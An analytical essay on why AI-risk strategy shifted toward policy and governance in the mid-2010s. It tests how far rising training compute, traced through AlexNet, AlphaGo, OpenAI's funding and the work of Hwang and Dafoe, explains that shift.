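# Why AI-risk strategy turned to governance in the mid-2010s, and how far compute-heavy AI explains it

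## What changed in AI-risk strategy between 2012 and 2019

Since about 2000 a small community of researchers, writers and donors has worried that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Its members disagree about how likely that is and what to do about it. AI-risk strategy covers the practical questions of who will build the most advanced systems, who could influence the builders, and where money and careers would help most. In 2012 the work consisted largely of theory and public outreach at a few small institutes. By 2019 the community was also funding a policy centre at Georgetown University in Washington and a governance programme at Oxford. The turn to governance is this shift of attention, money and people toward policy, institutions and cooperation, roughly between 2014 and 2019.

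One explanation for the turn to governance is that AI research came to need so much computing power that only a few rich companies could do it. Since a safety group could not hope to outbuild those companies, getting them governed was a more realistic goal. This explanation is plausible, but there are competing ones.

### The small-team expectation

Before the turn, many in the community believed that a small group, perhaps a safety group itself, could build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can) through a conceptual breakthrough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was at the centre of that early community. It meant to build AI as well as study it. Until 2006, its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create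 a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field. Holden Karnofsky, later a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, met people from this circle in 2007. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he recalled that MIRI staff seemed to think it a real possibility that they would build AGI themselves, with a substantial lead over any other group. Karnofsky was a sceptic writing some years later, and he counted this among his reasons for thinking MIRI's plans unrealistic, but the tax forms support his account, at least for the early period.

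The expectation rested on a view of how AI progress works. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records Yudkowsky defending that view against the economist Robin Hanson, in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. In Yudkowsky's scenario, which *Tracing the steps* summarises, AI begins as "a brain in a box in a basement". The program rewrites its own source code, each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and from a very small start it outcompetes the rest of the world. Hanson asked whether such a small nucleus would end up in control, or whether the whole civilisation would take part. If Yudkowsky was right and the missing ingredient is an idea, then hardware and payroll matter little, almost anyone might build the AI, and regulators would not know whom to watch. The useful thing to do is then to work out the theory of safe AI before somebody has the idea, and perhaps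 to have the idea first. By October 2013 Yudkowsky was less insistent about who the builder should be. He told Karnofsky, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), that the AI did not necessarily have to be built at MIRI. But he added that he had never had much hope of approaching a random project on the verge of disaster and handing over results that would make its AI safe. Someone with that view of other projects would not put much faith in cooperation among companies.

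### Compute, strategy and governance

The opposite belief, the few-firms picture, is that the most advanced AI will come from a few well-funded, visible organisations because it needs a lot of compute and capital. Compute is the hardware and processing used to train or run an AI system. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

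By the middle of the decade, the evidence that could support the few-firms picture was public. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) listed the heavily funded laboratories that had started since 2010. They included DeepMind, which Google had bought for $500 million, Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI, whose funders had committed $1 billion. Karnofsky used the list to argue about timing. He thought that experts who extrapolated from past progress might be overlooking how much money had since come in. He drew no conclusion there about who could be governed. In a companion post that month, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he still allowed that a relatively small number of conceptual breakthroughs might have very general applications. A person could therefore know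 about the rich laboratories and keep part of the older view, so mentioning them does not by itself show that a writer believed the few-firms picture.

The same posts introduced the term transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three alternative tests. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The third test was whether an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or weapons, was itself the main driver of the transition. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, whereas the older term, superintelligence, described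 a mind. The newer definition therefore includes military and labour-market effects from the start and doesn't require a single superhuman machine.

In the mid-2010s, research on how people and institutions should respond as advanced AI approached was usually called AI strategy. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, then the officer in charge of that subject at Open Philanthropy, distinguished strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors react to advanced AI, from misalignment risks, which depend on whether the systems reliably do what people want. Some used "strategy" more broadly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, interviewed in the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, included deciding which kinds of safety research would be in short supply.

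The name of the field then changed from strategy to governance. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor at Yale, called for research on "AI grand strategy" (Dafoe 2017), but by 2018 the term was "AI governance". It covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions, public and private, that shape how AI is developed and used. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, distinguished it from AI safety, which deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, while governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, added that "governance" can be descriptive, meaning the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, or normative, meaning a good set of such processes. Counts of the term "AI governance" overstate the growth of this work, because some of what looks new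 in 2018 is the strategy work of 2015 under another name.

### The turn by date

The table lists the main events. The dates and sums come mostly from three chronologies: *Timeline of AI safety*; *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events that one person compiled; and, for the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*. Those for the early grants come from AI Impacts' survey of spending, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

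| Date | Event | Bearing on governance |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom, head of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, publishes *Superintelligence* | The risk argument reaches a wide public |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, holds a conference in Puerto Rico | AI builders from companies and universities meet specialists in economics, law and ethics |
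| December 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit laboratory, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman | A well-funded laboratory declares an interest in the risks |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority | Its plans put strategy and policy analysis beside technical research |
| 2016 to 2017 | The first grants for strategy and policy work come into use | Musk and Open Philanthropy fund a strategy centre at Oxford; a small team on the global politics of AI forms at Yale |
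| August 2018 | Dafoe publishes his research agenda, first drafted in July 2017 | The field has a list of questions and a name |
| 2019 | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opens at Georgetown | Open Philanthropy gives $55 million over five years |

Only the later lines concern governance in a strict sense, since the book and the conference dealt with AI risk in general and OpenAI was a laboratory. Funding for governance came late. Apart from the CSET grant, the governance grants in *A genealogy of AI safety* amount to $0.4 million in 2018 and $1.5 million in 2020. Dafoe (2018) still described the field as in its infancy in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, his report on the Oxford programme, by then called GovAI.

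Governance also did not mean regulation at first. In May 2016 Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it could slow useful systems that posed few risks or drive research underground or abroad. He worried that paying people to discuss misuse would give them a reason to stir up such regulation. He wanted to fund credible analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts argued against it.

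Technical safety research, meanwhile, grew faster than strategy did, at least to begin with. Seb Farquhar, who wrote the survey that AI Impacts published, estimated the budgets of organisations working explicitly on existential risk from machine superintelligence. In 2014 nearly all of the work took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes and the total was about $6.6 million. In his breakdown, technical work went from $0.95 million to $4.66 million over those two years and AI strategy from $0.80 million to $1.50 million. Strategy's share of the total therefore fell by half, from about 46% to about 23%. (His text and his breakdown disagree about how fast strategy grew in 2016, roughly 20% in the one and 60% in the other, but on either figure it lagged behind the total, which doubled.)

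These figures are rough, because Farquhar left out people working on near-term AI policy and guessed a flat $300,000 for each company researcher. He also suspected that funding for non-technical work had lagged because there was no clear way to train people for it. If he was right, low spending in 2016 need not mean low interest. Still, the figures rule out the idea that the community gave up technical research for politics. It added governance work as well as redirecting existing effort, and some of the people doing that work were new. Dafoe, for example, came from political science, and newcomers like him may have had no small-team expectation to abandon.

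### Four explanations and how to test them

The compute explanation is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, made progress depend on hardware and capital that only a few visible firms had, so governing those firms looked possible but outcompeting them did not. A second explanation is that strategy changed because of the arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave reasons for caution and cooperation that hold however much hardware AI needs. A third is that AI researchers became willing to discuss the risk, at Puerto Rico and afterwards, which gave safety advocates a hearing in laboratories and ministries that had previously ignored them. The political explanation is that governments took up AI for their own reasons after 2016, creating demand for advice and jobs for people who could give it.

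All four explanations could be partly true. Compute might explain why people approached companies in particular, and politics might explain why so many of the jobs were in Washington. But showing that a factor was present at the time isn't enough to show that it was a cause. Three kinds of evidence can help: the order of events, the reasons people gave when they acted, and comparison with people who did not turn to governance.

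The order of events is the easiest evidence to check but also the easiest to get wrong, because a change of strategy has several dates. Someone changes their mind, later makes a decision, and later still signs a grant, and the money takes months to reach a researcher. Farquhar assumed that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants spent none of the money that year and only 37% of it in 2016. The date of the decision is the best one to use, where there is one. Political events after 2016 therefore cannot have caused Open Philanthropy's choice of May 2016, though they may well have affected the size of the CSET grant. For compute to explain a strategist's turn to governance, the strategist must already have believed that AI needs a great deal of it. A strategist who first writes about hardware in 2018 cannot have moved into policy because of it in 2015. Sometimes the dates will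 not be enough to identify the cause. Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference were only six months apart, for example, and many people encountered both.

Reasons people gave at the time are better evidence than reasons they recalled later. By about 2020, anyone looking back knew that large models had become the dominant approach, and might naturally remember having seen it coming. A grant write-up or career guide from 2016 avoids that problem, although its writers had readers to persuade and may have picked their reasons to suit them. What a document omits is also evidence, but weaker. If a long public document sets out a funder's reasons without mentioning compute, the funder probably wasn't consciously motivated by it, unless the writer thought it too obvious to mention.

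Comparative evidence is the hardest to find, because it requires people who met the same supposed cause and did not turn to governance. MIRI is the best-documented case. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, it moved from research to communications and policy only in 2024. Its staff already knew about the risk before *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to what MIRI had been arguing for years. If such arguments were enough to turn an organisation toward governance, MIRI should have turned about a decade earlier than it did. AI Impacts noted that MIRI's 2014 technical agenda also placed little emphasis on deep learning. This is what the compute explanation would predict, since people who do not expect neural networks to lead to general AI have less reason to care who owns the hardware. But MIRI is only one organisation,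 and its researchers had spent years on a mathematical programme; people do not readily drop work they are good at. A better comparison would hold skills and employer fixed and vary only beliefs about compute.

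## How AI research became compute-heavy and moved into company laboratories

The few-firms picture combines two beliefs. The first, that a handful of rich companies employ the leading researchers, could be known from business news by early 2014. Evidence for the second, that nobody without a company's computers can keep up with those researchers, came several years later. As late as 2016, one of the people best placed to judge it still thought ideas mattered more than computing power.

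### Two graphics cards and 16,000 cores

Accounts of how AI research became compute-heavy usually start with AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports training a neural network with 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. On test photographs, the network's five best guesses missed the right category 18.9% of the time, considerably better than any earlier system. Training took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), which people bought for video games but which also suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. AlexNet showed that compute mattered, but also that a university department could afford enough of it.

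OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute used to train AlexNet in two ways. The first counts the operations needed to process 1.2 million images 90 times each, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as running the network, so the total is nearly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The second multiplies the speed of the two graphics cards by the training time, assuming they did useful work a third of the time, and gives almost the same answer. OpenAI's preferred unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet needed between 0.005 and 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

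Google had already tried using much more hardware. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), presented at a conference in 2012, its researchers trained a network on unlabelled images for three days, using 1,000 computers with a total of 16,000 processor cores. They suspected that earlier networks had learned only simple features, such as edges, partly because researchers kept shrinking their models and datasets to shorten training. Their network learned to detect whole classes of object and improved on earlier results in recognising ImageNet photographs. So by the end of 2011, the argument that more compute would produce better AI was in print, supported by results from a company's cluster. But AlexNet, which came soon after, suggested that such a large cluster was not necessary.

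### Companies hire the researchers

In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a small company set up by the three AlexNet authors. Facebook opened its AI laboratory that December under Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up. Reports of the price differ. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives about £400 million, while a University of Alberta timeline says the price was reportedly over $500 million. At the exchange rate of the time, $500 million was well below £400 million.

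The researchers' best-known work had needed very little compute, so these deals are weak evidence that compute was already pulling research into companies. By OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games took about 0.00003 petaflop/s-days to train, roughly a two-hundredth of what AlexNet took. Two other influential ideas of the period, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, came from graduate students who later joined Google and OpenAI. Generative adversarial networks took no more compute than AlexNet, and variational autoencoders took far less. Google was evidently paying for people. Some of them may have moved because they expected to need bigger machines later, but salaries and data explain the moves at least as well.

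The growth in hardware shows up a little later. The table gives some of OpenAI's estimates.

| System | Built at | Hardware and training time | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images (2012) | University of Toronto | 2 GPUs, 5 to 6 days | 0.005 to 0.006 |
| VGG, images (2014) | University of Oxford | 4 GPUs, 15 days | about 0.1 |
| DeepSpeech2, speech (2015) | Baidu | 16 GPUs, 5 days | about 0.3 |
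| Xception, images (2016) | Google | 60 GPUs, 30 days | 5 |
| Neural Architecture Search, automated network design (2016) | Google | 800 GPUs, 28 days | 22 to 31 |

OpenAI chose systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so the table does not represent ordinary research. A university group was still among these heavy users in 2014. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, because few people had the software to train on more.

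### AlphaGo's hardware

AlphaGo was the first famous AI success with a long published list of hardware. In October 2015, DeepMind's program beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil. No program had previously beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues described the method in January 2016 in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a network to imitate expert moves, which took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. They then spent a day improving it through play against earlier versions of itself and a week training a second network to judge who was winning, each on 50 GPUs. The total was about 1,450 GPU-days, compared with 11 for AlexNet, and the later chips were faster. This total excludes the machines that generated 30 million practice games.

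When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, Business Insider reported that DeepMind had used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. Those figures come from the January paper, so they describe the version that had played Fan Hui five months earlier. They also cover only the hardware used for playing, which was separate from the hardware used for training. The extra machines helped less than one might expect from those figures. Running on a single computer with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The large version, with 22 times as many GPUs, beat the single-computer version in 77% of their games.

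A reader in 2016 could reasonably have taken AlphaGo as evidence that progress depended on computing power or that it depended on better methods. According to *AlphaGo*, Google's blog post announcing the result, the training required "a huge amount of computing power". But Silver and colleagues stressed the method, noting that AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov, because it chose them better. Someone who already expected a conceptual breakthrough to be decisive could find support in that comparison.

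### "AI and Compute", May 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, measured the trend in compute by estimating how much went into training individual models. They thought this measure was more likely than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre to track the power of the best systems. Their sample was about 15 well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and for which enough detail was available. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

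Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo from late 2017 that learned without human games, training compute rose by more than 300,000 times. The doubling time was 3.4 months. The two figures fit together as follows:

- 300,000 is about 2^18.2, so the rise amounts to 18.2 doublings.
- 18.2 doublings at 3.4 months each take about 62 months, or a little over five years, which is roughly the gap between the two systems.
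- A year contains about 3.5 doublings, so compute grew between eleven- and twelvefold annually. OpenAI rounded this to ten.

Moore's law, the much older trend in computer chips, has a doubling time of about two years and would have given a sixfold rise over the same 62 months (OpenAI gives sevenfold). Training compute 300,000 times AlexNet's is about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI first gave the doubling time for AI training compute as 3.5 months, the figure in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and later corrected it. The correction shortens the time implied for the 300,000-fold rise by less than two months.

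The cause of the growth in compute matters more than its exact speed in explaining why research became concentrated in a few firms. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and secondarily to better chips. Cheaper chips would have helped everyone, including small groups, but growth that comes from spending favours the organisations with the most money.

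But the same analysis contains good evidence against the view that only a few firms could do leading AI research, at least as of 2018. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. The grant that founded CSET, the policy centre at Georgetown, was several times larger. A wealthy donor could have bought the machines for a record-size training run, though keeping a laboratory at the forefront would have cost far more. OpenAI also listed recent important results that had needed little compute. One was the transformer, the network design behind later language models and the most important idea for the following years. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced it, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute, about fifteen times as much as AlexNet but only about one part in 20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero used.

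The rate of growth threatened to shut small groups out. If spending on hardware rose tenfold a year, $5 million would become $5 billion in three years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, July 2018) argued that experiments growing at this pace would soon become unaffordable. Growth has to slow once it exceeds every organisation's budget, and until then fewer and fewer organisations can keep up.

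Growth in training compute later slowed, or perhaps was never quite as fast as OpenAI's 2018 figure suggested. In 2019 OpenAI added older systems and found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, so the fast growth was recent. Later counts that included more systems gave a longer doubling time of 6.2 months for the period from 2012 to mid-2021. At that rate, compute would rise about a thousandfold in 62 months, far less than the 300,000-fold OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year, or doubling every five to six months. The samples differ and the later ones run past 2018, so the comparison does not show that OpenAI miscounted. But anyone who extrapolated the 2018 figure would have expected small groups to drop out sooner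 than the later rates imply.

### OpenAI discovers what it will cost

OpenAI's founders worried about Google before they worried about compute. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping people from developing AI, so he would like someone other than Google to develop it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it. When OpenAI launched that December, it announced $1 billion in commitments and expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that in the next few years (OpenAI, 2015).

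Much of that billion never arrived. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and Musk urged them to announce more so as not to sound hopeless. In its March 2024 account of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Outsiders could not know this. Karnofsky counted the billion among the signs of new money in the field in 2016, and Fortune (2019) still called it an endowment in July 2019.

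The emails that OpenAI (2024) published that December show the founders changing their minds about hardware. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, knew the evidence well, having co-written both the AlexNet and the AlphaGo papers. On 19 February 2016, three weeks after the AlphaGo paper came out, he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He thought large clusters were well worth having but said they "play a less important role". Computers might also be too slow, he said, but there was no way to tell.

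By 12 June 2017 Sutskever had changed his view, because researchers had learned to join hundreds of GPUs together on a single task. Previously, he reasoned, a large cluster had let a laboratory run many experiments side by side but could not make one big experiment go faster. Since nearly all progress came from big experiments run quickly, a university could compete with Google. Now an experiment a hundred times larger could finish in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster on which a laboratory could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI was already seeing this need for computing power as it taught a program to play the video game Dota 2, with each experiment using more than 1,000 processor cores.

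A month later he guessed that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million plus running expenses, and thought that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He still thought several ideas were missing, but he now expected people to find them once they had fast enough machines.

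OpenAI's later accounts give a slightly earlier date and a larger sum than the 2017 emails it published. In both of its 2024 accounts, OpenAI says the founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of compute, and in the March one it says they already saw a need for billions of dollars a year. The emails start in June 2017 and mention a total of under $10 billion. The phrase "billions per year" comes from Musk, who in December 2018 told the others to raise that much "immediately or forget it". Mid-2017 is the safer date, because OpenAI was defending itself in court and had a strong reason to show that its need for capital was early and large.

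Almost two years later, in March 2019, OpenAI changed its corporate form by creating OpenAI LP, a company under the non-profit's control whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and had decided to grow much faster than it first planned. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) also justified this deal by the capital it needed for computing power. Fortune pointed out that rival laboratories often belonged to cloud-computing companies and so did not pay market rates for server time. Fortune (2019) reported that by October Altman expected to need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably".

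OpenAI's founders had motives besides compute for planning a for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman in September 2017 that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had influenced them. In private notes from the same year, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* quotes from the court files, Brockman connected the plan with a wish to be free of Musk. In January 2018 he still listed remaining a non-profit among his aims. The cost of hardware explains why OpenAI sought very large sums better than it explains why the founders chose a for-profit structure, or when they chose it.

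### What was public in 2014, 2016 and 2018

When *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, it was public knowledge that Google and Facebook were recruiting the best-known researchers. There was no comparable evidence that progress depended on these companies' computers. Google's 16,000-core experiment suggested that it might, but the most celebrated results of the time had used only a few GPUs. Strategists could therefore see that AI research was moving into a few firms, but they had no published reason to think it would have to stay there.

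AlphaGo's hardware became public on 28 January 2016, about three months before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority. This could have influenced the decision, but AlphaGo was one project in one game, and Sutskever did not conclude from it that compute mattered more than ideas. The general trend became public only in May 2018, along with the finding that spending drove it. OpenAI's need for billions of dollars became public in March 2019, although a few people connected with the field may have heard of it sooner. Karnofsky, for example, was on OpenAI's board by then.

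The compute explanation therefore fits the later part of the turn to governance much better than the beginning. By the time CSET opened in 2019, its founders and funder could have read the case that AI depended on compute in OpenAI's posts. The explanation works for a decision made in 2014 or 2015 only if someone had worked this out before published results showed it. That is possible, since people had argued about hardware and AI for decades.

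## The case that compute made governance the sensible strategy

A strategist who accepted in 2018 that the best AI systems needed enormous amounts of compute still had to decide what to do about it. At its strongest, the argument from compute to governance has six steps:

1. The leading AI systems need scarce hardware and a great deal of capital.
2. Only a few organisations can therefore build them.
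3. Outsiders can see who those organisations are, where their chips come from and where their data centres stand.
4. A safety group outside those organisations cannot build general AI first.
5. Governments and advocates can, however, persuade, regulate or strike agreements with a few visible organisations.
6. Policy work is therefore a better use of money and careers than a rival project.

The steps do not all depend on one another. The claim that outsiders cannot win depends only on cost, because a safety group that cannot pay for hardware loses to a company that can, whether or not anyone knows what the company is doing. The claim that the builders are governable also depends on visibility, because nobody can regulate a laboratory without knowing that it exists. The conclusion is only that regulation looks more likely to succeed than a rival project, so a donor can accept it and still think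 that regulation will probably fail.

### Two effects of expensive hardware

Expensive hardware could have changed a strategist's mind in two ways. It could have ruled out the old plan, because a small group could no longer hope to build AI first. It could also have made a new plan possible, because a few known companies are easier to influence than an unknown number of small teams.

Either effect alone could be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 2012 a donor thinks a safety group's own AI project has a 2% chance of averting a catastrophe, and that the same money spent on policy has a 1% chance. The donor funds the project. If rising hardware costs then cut the project's chance to 0.1%, policy becomes the better choice even though its own chance is still 1%. If instead the project's chance stays at 2% but the likely builders turn out to be five well-known companies,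 policy's chance might rise to 3%, which would also make it the better choice.

The closing effect matters only to people who had taken the old plan seriously, and they might respond by going into policy, giving up, or taking a job at Google. The opening effect favours governance specifically, and it could attract a political scientist who had never thought of building AI. The compute explanation therefore needs evidence of the opening effect in particular, ideally from people who recommended policy work because there were few builders or because hardware was easy to monitor.

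### Hwang on chips as a point of control

The closest match from the period is Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2018, two months before OpenAI's figures on training compute. Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, expected new specialised chips to let people run trained models almost anywhere, including on a phone. But he thought that training the most sophisticated models would still happen in a small number of places, among those who could afford to own or rent the machines.

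Hwang found even more concentration among the companies that design and make chips. In the third quarter of 2017, Nvidia had 72.8% of the GPU market and AMD had the rest. Both design chips and pay other companies to make them, and in 2016 one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, had 59% of that contract business. An advanced factory could cost up to $20 billion. He concluded that hardware was more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor, and "less able to evade efforts to govern it". He had in mind tools such as export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chip-making and industry standards.

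That covers much of the argument, but Hwang used it for a different purpose. He was worried about surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states, and his conclusion does not depend on whether a safety group could build AI itself. He thought chips were attractive to regulators partly because AI would have many users, not only because the builders were few. Companies and researchers were then writing ethical principles for AI, and he expected these to become harder to enforce as more people used the technology.

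A government that can see the hardware also may not be able to control it. By Hwang's figures, about three-quarters of the world's advanced chip-making capacity in 2015 was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China. He expected competition over chips to make AI a flashpoint between the United States and China, which would make agreements harder to reach.

Hwang complained that most writing on the social effects of AI said nothing about computing power beyond noting how much it had grown. For example, he cited a 2016 White House report that mentions powerful computers only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress. He was looking at reports by governments, academics and civil-society groups, so he may have missed what AI-risk strategists were saying to one another. Still, the argument that AI's reliance on chips made governance a sensible strategy was evidently not common in 2016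 and 2017, when recipients began using the first grants for strategy and policy work.

### How little Dafoe's agenda says about compute

Dafoe's research agenda of August 2018 matters more to the history because it gave the new field its list of questions, but compute has a small part in it. He names computing power as one of five likely inputs to AI progress, along with talent, data, insight and money, and asks researchers to measure them all. There he cites Hwang's paper and OpenAI's estimate of how fast training compute was growing. Both came out in 2018, after he had written his first draft in July 2017.

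The agenda does discuss the possibility that a few firms will dominate AI, but for reasons that have more to do with customers than with chips. Dafoe traced it to returns to scale. A better service attracts customers, whose data improves the service further. Developing an AI service is also expensive, while serving one more customer costs little. He warned that if these trends continued, a few firms could capture most of the value from AI services. This passage presents concentration as a problem for governance to deal with, whereas the six-step argument relies on concentration to make governance practical.

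Dafoe comes nearer to treating compute as a point of control when he asks how a government or company might close off AI research or assets such as compute, but he raises this as an open question. He also sketches four kinds of international body, the most powerful of which is named after a 1940s proposal for an agency that would itself control dangerous nuclear materials. He describes this body as a worldwide monopoly on developing AI, not as a controller of chips, though chips would be an obvious counterpart to uranium.

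The agenda also gives reasons to doubt that visible builders would reach an agreement. Dafoe lists six conditions that make international cooperation more likely, and he thought AI compared badly with other fields on four of them:

- The parties need to agree on what compliance would consist of.
- They need to be able to verify it easily, publicly and quickly.
- Neither side should face a great risk if the other cheats.
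- Neither side should have much to gain by cheating.

He was more hopeful about the remaining two. Both sides might come to see an unrestricted race as an existential danger, and relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with those in other arms races. He also thought technical research might make agreements easier to verify. He does not list a small number of parties as a condition, although the argument from compute depends on there being few.

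Dafoe seems to take for granted that somebody else will build advanced AI. In the scenario that opens the agenda, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months, and researchers have to work out what to advise the laboratory, governments and the public. Dafoe had either given up on the small-team plan or never thought it a serious option, but the scenario does not show that compute was the reason.

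Dafoe gave other reasons for the work when he presented it to an audience. According to the summary of his 2017 talk, research was needed because superhuman AI might arrive soon, perhaps within two decades, and could badly destabilise international politics. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he described the new Oxford centre as a continuation of the Future of Humanity Institute's long-standing work on superintelligence.

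The case for governance that he made with colleagues did not depend on compute, either. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2020), a chapter whose first version dates from 2016, argued from race dynamics and coordination failures. It said that "nobody is sure when advanced AI will be created, where, or by whom", though it granted that some places were less likely than others. This uncertainty helped the argument, because people who cannot tell who will win have a reason to agree in advance to share the gains, much as they might buy insurance. The few-firms picture weakens that reason, because a company that expects to win has less to gain from sharing.

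Compute later became a subject in its own right, as in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Of its 19 authors, five worked at OpenAI and four at GovAI. A reader who came to the field through work like this could easily assume that compute was the original reason for the field.

### Whether the builders would stay visible

Google's AI work was not secret in 2018. But the argument depends on AI developers staying visible, and that depends partly on whether they have a reason to hide. Dafoe attributed the openness of AI research to researchers' desire for recognition and to a scientific ethos. He thought this openness could end if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as important to military or economic power. Governance would also matter most in those circumstances.

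Rules based on how much hardware a company uses give it a reason to understate the amount, split the work among several sites or move to a country with looser rules, much as Karnofsky had feared in 2016. A large data centre is hard to hide, which limits such evasion, but the purpose of the work inside is much easier to keep secret.

Hwang himself warned that hardware might not remain a good point of control. He pointed to federated learning, in which many separate machines each train on their own data and share updates to a common model. If that worked for the largest models, there would be no single site to inspect. Other researchers were trying to train systems on far fewer examples, which could reduce the need for computing power. Hwang also warned that worries about access to chips might speed up such research, so a government that restricted chips could weaken its own control. He still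 thought it more likely that effective systems would continue to need a lot of compute.

Outsiders would still have much to find out about a laboratory even if it were perfectly visible. Dafoe asked how well they could recognise a safe system, which they would need to do to check compliance without intrusive inspections. Copies of a model can also spread once a company has trained it, and Hwang noted that specialised chips would let malicious users run models without the cloud services that might otherwise detect and stop them. The visibility of big data centres therefore helps more with regulating how companies train AI than with regulating how people use it.

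### Joining or founding a laboratory

The argument's more serious weakness is that it compares policy work with only one alternative. Someone who thinks a few rich companies will build the most advanced AI could also join one and try to make it more careful, or raise money to start another.

OpenAI's founders chose to build AI. They learned how much hardware they would need only after founding the lab, so compute does not explain why they founded it, but it largely explains why they sought investors' money in 2019. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's analysis of the compute trend, left and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which also trains large models. He probably knew the evidence on compute as well as almost anyone, and it did not lead him to choose policy over building AI.

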